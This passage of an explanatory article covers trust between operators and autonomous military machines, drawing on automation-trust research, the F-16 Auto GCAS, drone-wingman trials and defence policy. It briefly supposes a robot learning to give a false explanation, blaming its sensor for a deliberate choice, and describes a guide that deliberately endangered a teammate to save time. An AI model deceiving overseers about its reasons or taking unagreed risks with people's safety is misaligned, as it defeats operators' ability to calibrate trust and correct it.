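# Mission Objectives and Operator Trust in Military and Robotic Teammates: Which Should Come First

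## What does it mean to trade a mission against a teammate's trust?

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share a job. The machine makes some decisions by itself, and a person supervises it, works beside it or acts on its advice. Armed forces use such teams for scouting, flying and carrying supplies. The action that would finish the job fastest is sometimes one the person does not expect. Such actions can weaken the person's trust, and people who lose trust in a machine override it or switch it off.

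A scout robot is driving to a ridge to watch a road for the patrol behind it. Its operator has planned a route along a treeline and keeps a thumb on the stop control. Halfway there, the robot detects that a stream on the map has dried up. Driving along the bed would save six minutes, so the robot leaves the route. The operator's screen still shows the stream, so the robot appears to be heading for water, and the operator can't tell whether it has found a shortcut or its navigation has failed. Stopping the robot would lose the six minutes and perhaps more, while letting it continue would risk the robot on a judgement that nobody has explained.

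### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from two reviews of how people work with automation, *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other researchers define it as a willingness to be vulnerable. Combining the two gives a working definition: trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a machine because they expect it to serve their goals.

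Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the machine's action or advice, or leaving it unwatched. Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance because trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator who distrusts the scout may still let it run because they need both hands for the radio. Another may trust it but take over because they are more confident in their own driving. F-16 pilots can also end their reliance on an automatic collision-avoidance system entirely by switching it off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) examined pilots' trust in that system.

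Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves trust, whatever people feel about it. Lee and See plotted trust against the machine's capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Trust above the line is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Trust calibration means bringing a person's trust onto that line for the situation at hand. For example, an operator can be right to trust the scout on a steep slope and right to doubt its reading of wet ground, a difference that one overall trust rating would hide.

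Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on a machine too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. They defined disuse as using it too little, and found that false alarms were a common cause. Lee and See gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

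Appropriate reliance means relying on the machine when it is right or better placed than the operator, and not otherwise. Good calibration helps but does not guarantee it. Someone who knows that a machine is right nine times in ten may still accept its answer the one time it is wrong.

### The team's mission and the machine's own task

The scout's task is to reach the ridge quickly. The team mission is for the patrol to observe the road without losing anyone, and that may depend on things the robot's planner doesn't include. Suppose the operator has told a mortar team that nothing friendly will be in the streambed. The shortcut is then bad for the mission, and the operator is right to be alarmed. A designer who scored the robot on arrival time would wrongly record this as performance lost for the sake of trust, because arrival time doesn't measure whether the team mission succeeds.

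People handle such trade-offs by habit. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes teamwork as resting on a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement under which members typically relax their own shorter-term goals for the sake of the team's longer-term ones. A planning program does this only if someone has included the wider mission in what it optimises.

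A rough way to distinguish the two kinds of conflict is to ask whether a commander who knew everything the robot and the operator know would approve the detour. If not, the robot's own task conflicts with the mission, and the remedy is to give the robot a better objective. If the commander would approve but the operator would still press stop, the conflict is between the mission and the operator's trust.

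Military doctrine makes this trade harder to judge than it would be in a warehouse. Under mission command, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Meaningful Human Command*, orders specify the result but not the method ("what not how"), and subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within the commander's intent. A scout robot that leaves the treeline may therefore be doing what a good corporal would do. But the corporal has that freedom because corporal and commander trust each other. Drawing on a 2020 assessment of the doctrine, Hepworth and colleagues list mutual trust as a principle that does not carry over to machines, while intent, orders and initiative carry over only in some contexts. A designer who gives a robot the corporal's freedom still needs a substitute for that trust.

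### When the conflict is real

The conflict between mission and trust usually starts when the robot surprises its supervisor. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021) modeled a situation much like the scout's. The robot and its supervisor have different models of the task, so the optimal plan in the robot's model can look wrong to the supervisor. They score each plan by its distance from the plan the supervisor expects, with zero as a perfect match. An explicable plan matches those expectations, even if it is less efficient. If the robot and supervisor shared the same model, the expected plan would also be the optimal one, and there would be nothing to trade. The size of the conflict therefore depends on how far apart the two models are and how much efficiency the robot would lose by following the expected plan.

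Lee and See noted that a gap between what operators expect and what automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. More intelligent machines may widen that gap because, as Klein and colleagues pointed out, making an agent more adaptable can also make it less predictable.

Explaining would close the gap, but Zahedi and Sreedharan's model adds the cost of the messages that justify a plan to the cost of carrying it out. If the scout can show the operator a picture of the dry bed in thirty seconds, the six-minute saving easily outweighs the time spent explaining. It may not if the radio link is failing or the operator is busy with something more urgent.

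The trade also depends on timing. A supervisor who has little trust in the robot watches it more and stops it sooner. In the model, a robot that does what the supervisor expects under those conditions gives up some output now but gains freedom later, because the supervisor comes to trust it more and monitor it less. Zahedi and Sreedharan computed the best policy for a robot facing four levels of trust. Under most of the settings they tried, the best policy was to follow the expected plan at the two lower levels and the most efficient plan at the two higher ones.

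They also tested this policy on 79 people, nearly all of them university students, who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds using a map that differed from the robot's. In each round, participants could either watch the robot and stop it if they chose, or leave it unwatched and label images for extra points. They lost 200 points if an unwatched robot failed. By the last round, participants whose robot always took its most efficient plan rated their trust at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.55 when the robot chose at random between the most efficient plan and the one the participant expected, and 0.74 when it adapted to the participant's trust. A robot that always followed the expected plan gained trust even faster, but its routes and the monitoring took much more time in total.

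The direction of these results is more informative than their size. The researchers chose the penalties for crossing or clearing rubble on the robot's map, and the savings depend on those penalties. They also excluded participants who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, which removed the people who left it unwatched from the start.

A deeper limit is that Zahedi, Sreedharan and their co-authors assume the robot's model of the task is correct. Under that assumption, a supervisor who stops watching loses nothing. In the field, though, the scout's sensors may have mistaken wet mud for dry gravel, and then the mission's best protection is a supervisor ready to stop the scout. Where the model might be wrong, the researchers suggest that the planner include a chance of unobserved failure, so that the robot does not build up more trust than it has earned.

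### What acceptance does to a better machine

A designer who cares only about the mission still has to care about how operators rely on a machine's advice. If the advice is right 90% of the time and the operator, working alone, is right 75% of the time, an operator who accepts the advice in half of all cases, regardless of whether it is right, and decides the rest alone lowers the team's accuracy to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5%, below the machine's 90%.

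Now the engineers improve the machine by five points, to 95%, but the new version behaves in ways that unsettle the operator, who accepts only 30% of its advice. The team's score falls to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 75% = 81%.

In general, team accuracy is *h* + *a*(*m* − *h*), where *h* is the operator's accuracy alone, *m* is the machine's accuracy and *a* is the share of advice accepted. After the upgrade, the team would gain only if acceptance stayed above 37.5%. When the machine is less accurate than the operator, *m* − *h* is negative and accepting more advice lowers the team's accuracy, which is a reason not to pursue acceptance for its own sake.

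This assumes that acceptance does not depend on correctness, and that the operator is right 75% of the time in whichever cases they decide themselves. Real operators can often tell good advice from bad to some degree. If every piece of advice in the accepted 30% were right, the team would reach 82.5%, the same as before the upgrade, so even perfect judgement about which advice to take would only make up for the low acceptance rate.

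*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a loss of this kind in an experiment with real people. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They could accept its answer, or give up a small reward to get an answer that was certain to be right. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the upgrade only removed old errors, but if it introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than teams with no upgrade. Unlike in the arithmetic, the loss occurred because the workers had learned where the AI went wrong and the upgrade put that knowledge out of date.

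Ordinary retraining can easily cause this. In a separate test without human participants, Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 cases instead of 200. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but it made errors on 60% of the cases that the old model had got right. Penalising new errors during training reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy at first, but further reductions lowered accuracy more.

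### Five ways to rank them

Designers can prioritize the mission and trust in at least five ways, each with a different instruction for the scout at the streambed.

| Ranking | What the designer asks for | What the scout does |
|---|---|---|
| Mission first | The best expected mission result, with trust left out of the calculation | Takes the streambed |
| Trust first | Whatever most raises the operator's trust | Keeps to the treeline |
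| Trust as a means to the mission | The best result over many outings, counting the effect of trust on later interventions | Keeps to the treeline early on, takes the streambed once the operator is unlikely to press stop |
| Trust as a minimum requirement | A completed mission in which trust never falls below a set level | Takes the streambed only if trust should stay above that level |
| Calibration in place of either | Trust that matches what the machine can do here | Shows the dry bed and how sure its sensors are, so that the operator can judge |

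It is harder to build a robot that puts the mission first than to claim to have built one. A robot that optimises its own arrival time puts its own task first instead, and some complaints about mission-first design are really about this behaviour.

Treating trust as a means still puts the mission first, but takes people's reactions into account. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) programmed a table-clearing robot to maximise its total reward over time, a number based on team performance and not directly on trust. The robot still moved plastic bottles before it reached for a wine glass, because people who had seen it handle the bottles were less likely to stop it from taking the glass. Chen and colleagues also found that maximising trust alone does not always give the best performance, so treating trust as a means can lead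 to different actions than putting trust first.

A minimum trust requirement works differently, because extra output can't make up for breaching it. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier planners had treated trust only as an implicit influence on performance, and they made it part of the task. In their example, an automated car must visit three junctions in order, the driver's trust must never drop below 2 on a seven-point scale, and on arrival there must be at least an even chance that trust is 6 or higher. The planner looks for the route most likely to satisfy the whole specification, so a trip that reaches every junction but lets trust fall below 2 counts as a failure. Someone still has to choose these thresholds, and the car can only estimate trust from the driver's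 behavior.

Designers who aim for calibration follow Lee and See's rule: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Sometimes that means lowering an operator's trust, which a trust-first designer would never set out to do. It can also mean building a less capable machine. Lee and See raised the possibility that simpler automation might sometimes serve a team better than a more capable system whose workings people cannot follow. To use this ranking, designers need a way to tell whether people relied on the machine at the right moments, such as counting how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice. They also need a rule for when the scout has reached the streambed and the operator has no time to look at the screen.

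## How have armed forces ranked the two in practice?

The US Air Force ranked the requirements for its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software on F-16 fighters. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Lyons and colleagues (2015) list the designers' three requirements in order of priority. The first, "do no harm", means that the system must not hurt the pilot or the aircraft. The second, "do not impede", means that it must not interfere with the mission. The third is "avoid collision", which is the system's purpose.

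### Why avoiding the ground came last

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributed 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Warnings to pilots had stopped helping. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues) traced the system's history shortly before it entered service in 2014. Pilots were turning warning systems off because of nuisance activations, which are alarms or automatic actions that the operator judges unnecessary or too early. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning, and a conscious one could misread it or respond badly. A Pentagon safety study of 2005–06 found that the crash rate had not changed despite the many ground warning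 systems added to aircraft.

Auto GCAS can recover an aircraft even if the pilot is unconscious. But an unnecessary recovery during an attack run is more serious than a false alarm, because it pulls the aircraft off its target instead of just distracting the pilot. If this happened often, pilots would soon switch the system off and lose its protection.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one version of the system prevents 98% of crashes and never annoys pilots, so they always leave it on. Another version reacts sooner and prevents every crash when it is on, but pilots have switched it off on 5% of the flights where they need it. The second version then prevents only 95% of crashes, and it would have to be on for more than 98% of those flights to beat the first. The real share of flights with it off might be higher than 5%, because pilots who fly low and manoeuvre hard have the most reason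 to switch off an intrusive system and also the most need of it.

The ranking also determines what the system does when its data are doubtful. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions of the software, gives the example of an orientation sensor that the system cannot verify. If the aircraft is upside down and the sensor shows it upright, an automatic pull-up could fly it into the ground. A system that put avoiding collisions first might take that risk, but this one puts "do no harm" first, so it shuts itself off.

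The designers ranked the pilot's safety and the pilot's mission above the machine's own task. They did not include trust in the ranking, and relied on pilots to accept a machine that followed it. In practice, this put the team mission first.

### Measuring a nuisance

An engineer can't apply "do not impede" until someone defines what impedes a pilot. Work on the system had begun in 1984, and the first version used a radar altimeter to measure the aircraft's distance from the ground. Later versions used a digital terrain map. The software locates the aircraft on the map, projects its path forward and compares that path with the terrain ahead. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. This design doesn't settle how long the software should wait before acting.

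By 1996 the programme had run out of American money, so its engineers looked abroad and Sweden joined. The following year the two countries ran flight tests to find out when pilots would consider a recovery premature. Niedober and colleagues write that pilots flew at terrain under different conditions and began the recovery themselves when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped the testers tell whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

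Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. The new tests produced a criterion based on time, which a single equation could approximate for all aircraft. A recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still miss the ground. The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget.

A margin measured in time works better than one measured in height because aircraft lose height faster in steeper dives. At 480 knots, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive loses about 600 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one in a 5-degree descent loses only about 100. A fixed margin of 600 feet, added to the height needed for the pull-up, would suit the steep dive. In the shallow descent, it would trigger a recovery more than eight seconds before the last moment, which would constantly interrupt a pilot flying low on purpose.

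Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. This fits how they judge danger themselves. According to Niedober and colleagues, a pilot looks for the best way out, estimates how hard the aircraft can turn or climb, and adds a margin for uncertainties such as poor visibility or turbulence.

The 1.5 seconds then became the engineers' allowance for error. Terrain maps, position sensors and predictions of the aircraft's path are all slightly wrong, so the system has to act a little early to be safe. The margins for all of these errors had to fit within the 1.5 seconds, so the pilots' tolerance determined how accurate the system had to be.

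The same number meant that a better warning system would not work. Earlier research had found that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, and a warning that early comes at least half a second too soon by the pilots' own standard. Niedober and colleagues concluded that no warning system could be free of nuisance warnings, and that the recovery had to be automatic.

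This result is odd if trust depends on leaving people in control, because the designers could avoid annoying pilots only by taking the decision away from them at the last moment. The engineers and test pilots seem to have accepted this. On a ten-level scale of automation, 80% of the 15 engineers surveyed said they would be comfortable with level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. In a companion study, 65% of the test pilots chose the same level.

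### What the test pilots trusted

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California about what had made them trust or distrust the system. Each interview lasted between 20 minutes and an hour. The absence of false alarms mattered most. Once the pilots were satisfied that the system would not interfere, they became much more willing to accept it.

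They also cared about reliability, which they had seen for themselves in testing. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of recorded crashes. Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's combat aircraft, reported that the test programme finished in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

The recovery also looked familiar, because the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity, much as pilots learn to do. That makes the plan explicable, and it seems to lose little effectiveness as a result, because a fighter has enough thrust to climb away from most trouble. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn quickly, so the FAA VAIL Project's versions for them choose between a straight climb and climbing turns to the left or right. A pilot may find three possible responses harder to predict.

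Two arrowheads on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. The test pilots said this helped them anticipate the system. Lyons and colleagues cautioned that the arrowheads also show how close the aircraft is to the last safe moment, so a pilot who believes the system will always step in might use them to fly lower or more aggressively than before. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did without it. If they take more risks, some of the safety gain disappears, and they may end up using the system as a combat tool, which nobody has tested it for.

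The interviews could not settle whether this happens. Test pilots know the system unusually well and are trained to withhold trust until they have evidence. The engineers described a similar "healthy skepticism", and when they marked their trust on a chart like Lee and See's, the average fell slightly on the side of distrust. Squadron pilots receive the finished system without having watched it pass hundreds of tests, so Niedober and colleagues called for a field study of them. One engineer had marked two points on the chart for pilots, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would stay out of the way. The same pilot could therefore be overconfident that the system will save the aircraft and still fear that it will interfere.

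### Lives saved and crashes allowed

The highest published count is the manufacturer's. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, but the counts probably differ because they were made at different times. An earlier count by the laboratory was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest rescue in July 2020.

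One of the rescued pilots was a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and could not have responded to a warning. The system rolled the diving aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder. In 2016 the system saved a pilot from the same squadron, who later met its testers at Edwards in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot. George and a photographer died in 2001 when their jet, which did not have the system, hit the ground, according to the U.S. Air Force.

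The number of rescues doesn't show how many pilots a different ranking would have saved, because no air force flew the same aircraft with "avoid collision" ranked first. The nearest comparison is with the older warning systems, which pilots switched off and which did not reduce the crash rate. That comparison supports the Air Force's choice, but the older systems also lacked an automatic recovery, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

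The ranking also has a drawback, which became clear within months of the system entering service. Before dawn on 1 December 2014, two F-16s took off on a combat mission from a base in the Middle East. The second aircraft had trouble with a landing-gear door, so the pair burned off fuel near the base before turning back to land. The lead pilot, an instructor with more than 740 flying hours, lowered the landing gear and followed the other aircraft down in extreme darkness. The lead F-16 descended continuously for the last 32 seconds. The pilot pulled back hard only in the final second and died when the aircraft struck the ground 9.5 nautical miles short of the runway.

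U.S. Air Force investigators found that the ground-avoidance systems were working normally. But lowering the landing-gear handle disables Auto GCAS, along with other ground warnings and a spoken altitude alert. The pilot would have had only a small flashing altitude cue in the corner of the head-up display.

The designers probably chose this because every landing is a descent towards the ground, and a system that stayed active might take control just before touchdown. That would break "do not impede" and quite possibly "do no harm". However, the landing-gear handle is a crude sign that a pilot is about to land. On a typical three-degree approach, an aircraft 9.5 nautical miles from the runway should still be about 3,000 feet up. A rule that also considered distance from the runway might have kept the protection on for longer, but it would have needed reliable runway data and created new ways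 to interfere with a landing by mistake. The crash is therefore a downside of the ranking as the designers applied it, and better sensing might reduce the risk of such crashes without changing the order.

This accident also contradicts the FAA VAIL Project's statement that F-16s had no crashes of this kind in the eight years after the system was installed. The statement could be true only if it excludes crashes in which the system was inactive, and those are the ones that show the ranking's drawbacks.

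Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an F-16 that crashed in South Korea in 2023 had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off and quickly lost both its navigation system and Auto GCAS. No ranking of requirements could have kept Auto GCAS running, but the case shows that a pilot can lose an automatic safeguard at the same time as the instruments needed to manage without it.

### Drone wingmen in late 2026

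Auto GCAS controls an aircraft for a few seconds and has one narrow job. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are a much harder case because these uncrewed jets are meant to fly with crewed fighters and carry out parts of the mission by themselves. The service is testing two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A.

The Air Force's drones progressed quickly in 2026. In July, Air Force Materiel Command announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target, and stressed that people had kept oversight of the weapon's release. An F-35 also flew in formation with a YFQ-44A that month. Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that by September the General Atomics aircraft was also flying beside crewed fighters, though real teaming trials were still to come. The fighter pilots did not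 control the drones on these flights.

That changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical instructions to one YFQ-44A. The drone's software determined how to carry them out, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, noted that the Air Force plans to pair the drones only with F-22s at first. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, described F-22 pilots as the drones' first airborne "quarterbacks". In November, drones running Shield AI software flew in a formation of several aircraft for the first time and practised fighting opponents beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

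This division of work creates the same problem as with the scout robot, but at much higher speed. A pilot who gives an instruction such as "cover the left side" leaves the drone to choose its route, height and timing. Some of those choices will surprise the pilot, who is also flying a fighter and can't study each one. There is little point in bringing a drone that the pilot constantly corrects, but a pilot who ignores it may miss a bad choice.

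Air Force leaders have mainly described trust as something that comes with experience. General Ken Wilsbach, the chief of staff, said after the October flight that the service must "test often, learn fast". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told a July roundtable that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time". *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall expected that basis to come from simulations and exercises as well as from flying. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit has already completed an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

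Simulation is useful for calibrating trust because a pilot can see a drone lose its data link or misread an order fifty times in a week without anyone losing an aircraft. A handful of successful demonstrations does not show pilots these failures and may leave them overconfident. But simulator practice calibrates trust only if the simulated drone fails in the same ways as the real one, and about as often. If its software is much more reliable than the version that flies, pilots will learn to trust the real drone too much.

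The service also needs more than experience. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions can settle some conflicts before a flight. If the commander has already authorised a drone to leave formation to avoid a missile, the pilot has less reason to treat the move as a malfunction. Doctrine can help in a similar way by setting out which decisions pilots should expect a drone to make and which it should refer to them.

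As with Auto GCAS, developers could also measure what pilots will tolerate before deciding how the drone should behave. Testers could have pilots direct simulated drones, record when they take back control, and ask whether they acted earlier or later than they meant to. The resulting nuisance budget for drone teammates would be harder to produce than the one for Auto GCAS, because all pilots want to avoid hitting a hillside but may disagree about whether a drone was wrong to break formation.

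### What the rules require

Official policy focuses more on keeping people responsible for machines than on ranking a machine's task against an operator's trust. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It applies to armed platforms, such as an armed drone wingman, but not to unarmed ones, such as a scout robot.

The directive issued in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires training in what the system can and cannot do. These requirements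 follow incidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

Testing has to be realistic and include opponents who adapt. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. After later changes, testers must check that safety features still work. But an updated drone could pass every safety test and still surprise pilots who knew the old version. Bansal and colleagues found this problem when a more accurate version of an AI made new errors that its users had not learned to expect.

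In one respect, the directive ranks human intent above the machine's own task, a ranking much like that of Auto GCAS. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits that its commander and operator intended, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. The directive does not, however, specify how much performance a designer should give up so that operators will trust a machine that already acts within those limits.

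Wider Pentagon policy has put more weight on speed. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. That puts fast adoption ahead of some kinds of assurance, which is not the same as putting performance ahead of operators' trust. But fast adoption can still conflict with trust, because a unit that receives new software every few weeks has little time to learn how each version fails.

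According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1 says AI will speed up decisions by processing large amounts of data, but warns that it lacks sensitivity to context. The note therefore calls for human judgement in some AI-supported processes, especially when the risks are high. It also says performance depends on the quality of the training and testing data. Before relying on a system, operators can therefore ask whether anyone tested it in conditions like theirs.

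Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on "dependable" AI published in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including the unarmed robots and office software that the American directive does not cover. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. These require people to remain clearly responsible for AI systems, with defined means of control throughout a system's life. The relevant people must understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must build in ways of achieving that. Teams must show that the system is reliable, robust and secure, and must keep testing it after it enters service. Defence organisations appoint senior officers to oversee all this.

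None of these rules ranks trust against performance. They mostly regulate trustworthiness by requiring testing and reliability, and they also require some of the conditions for calibrated trust, such as training and understandable controls. A project could meet them with a machine that always takes the fastest route or with one that always does what its operator expects. Whoever writes the requirements for a particular machine makes that choice, as happened with Auto GCAS.

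## What goes wrong when the mission always comes first?

A machine that must always put the mission first has to take whatever action seems likely to produce the best result, whether or not its human teammates expect it. This can backfire when the machine surprises them, exposes them to a risk they did not agree to, or changes where it makes mistakes after an upgrade. A designer who looks only at the machine's own results can miss these problems.

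### A shortcut nobody expected

A robot that can choose its route will sometimes leave the planned one, and people then have to judge the decision before they can see the result. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied a situation much like the scout's detour in *The Journey or the Destination*. They gave 82 people, mostly university students, a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. Each team had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies, and the participants counted red and blue barrels along the way as possible bombs. The researchers told participants to follow the planned route strictly because it had to match the helicopter pilot's plan.

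In a training mission, the robot kept to the plan and crossed the river by a bridge. In the main mission, the river had dried up, and the robot left its planned route to cross the riverbed before participants could see it. The robot turned silently for half of them, while for the other half a synthetic voice announced a faster route and explained that the river was dry. The researchers also varied the ending, telling half of the participants that they had arrived two minutes early and the rest that quicksand had blocked the crossing and they had missed the drop.

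Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale at four moments in the mission. Together these ratings measure perceived trustworthiness, which is how much people think the robot deserves trust. Just after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points higher than people who had not. Their ratings had stayed steady while the other group's fell. By the end of the mission this gap had narrowed to 0.8 points, half the 1.6-point gap between success and failure. Failure lowered the robot's rating about as much whether or not it had explained itself.

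People who heard the explanation reported no more workload than those who didn't, and they counted the barrels just as well. The explaining robot also gave regular spoken updates, so the voice itself might have raised its ratings. But the voice made no difference during training, when everything went to plan, which suggests that hearing the reason for the turn raised the ratings.

In the silent group, trust fell before anyone knew whether the riverbed was passable, so participants were not reacting to poor performance. The robot had stopped following the plan they had, and they could not tell a good detour from a navigation fault.

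The scenario also shows how easily a robot's own task can replace the mission. If the helicopter comes at a fixed time, arriving two minutes early gains almost nothing, while getting stuck loses the supplies. A robot that put the mission first would compare the chances of arriving on time by each route and give the two minutes very little weight. If the bridge offered a 97% chance, the robot would take the riverbed only if its chance were about as high, however much shorter it was.

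Designers can detect this problem from the timing of interventions. If operators often take over within seconds of a turn off the planned route, and stop good detours about as often as bad ones, they are reacting to the change of plan rather than the quality of the robot's decisions. Designers could replay the stopped runs in a simulator to estimate how many would have succeeded. Kox and colleagues could not observe interventions, because participants had to stay close to the robot and could not override it. For real missions, they suggest that a robot should ask permission before it leaves the plan, or that the team should agree beforehand when it may do so. The second option is better for a scout with a poor radio link.

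### A risk taken with someone else's safety

An explanation may do less good if it reveals that the machine put a teammate in danger to save time. A planning program can make this trade whenever its reward includes both speed and safety. Suppose it gains one point for each minute saved and loses 1,000 points if a teammate is injured. It will then choose a plan that adds a 1% chance of injury if that plan saves more than ten minutes. The person walking behind the robot may not know that someone chose those numbers.

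*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reactions to such a choice with their reactions to a mistake. In a computer simulation, 44 students each carried out two reconnaissance missions behind a guide whose job was to detect explosives. Half followed a robot and half a human soldier. An experimenter in the next room controlled the guide in both cases, though participants with the robot believed it was acting by itself.

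Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the guide then admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because the team was losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the participant had been in danger.

Participants rated the guide on a five-point scale before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation. Benevolence here means the guide acts in the participant's interest, and integrity means it follows principles the participant accepts. The table shows average ratings for human and robot guides combined.

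| Explanation given | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistake | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistake | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting a mistake raised the ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity, the last two almost to their starting levels. Explaining the choice raised only the ability rating, while benevolence fell further. The recovery in the ability rating after the admission was surprising, since the guide had just said that its equipment was inadequate. Some participants' comments suggested that this happened because they blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the guide was a robot.

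The researchers expected people to judge robots more harshly for mistakes and humans more harshly for deliberate choices, but they found no such difference. Both guides were on-screen characters that participants could not talk to, so a difference may still appear with a real soldier and a real robot.

The contrast between mistake and choice may also be smaller in practice. The admission of a mistake was close to an apology, while the explanation of the choice did not admit fault. The guide also revealed its priorities only after the explosion, so participants may have felt misled as well as endangered. Kox and colleagues expect stating the priorities before the mission to soften the reaction, but did not test this. They also note that soldiers, who may have learned to put the mission above their own safety, could be more understanding than students.

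The fall in benevolence ratings was not necessarily a bad result. The guide had put speed above the participant's safety, and the participant now knew it. In her doctoral thesis, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) shares Lee and See's goal of appropriate trust. By that standard, an honest account of a choice can be useful even if it lowers the ratings. Blaming the sensor for a deliberate choice would probably have repaired more trust, and a robot rewarded only for mission success could learn to give that false explanation.

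A single trust score can hide this kind of damage. In the missions where the guide explained its choice, the average of the three ratings was about 2.9 both before and after the explanation. Designers should therefore ask separately whether the robot is good at its job and whether it acts in the operator's interest. If the first rating recovers while the second keeps falling, people probably object to the robot's priorities. In the field, they might send the robot ahead but refuse to follow it. The experiment cannot confirm this because participants had to stay close to the guide whatever they thought of it.

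### An upgrade that makes the team worse

As the defective-objects experiment showed, a more accurate AI can make a team worse if it introduces new kinds of error. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure how well an upgrade fits what users have learned. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

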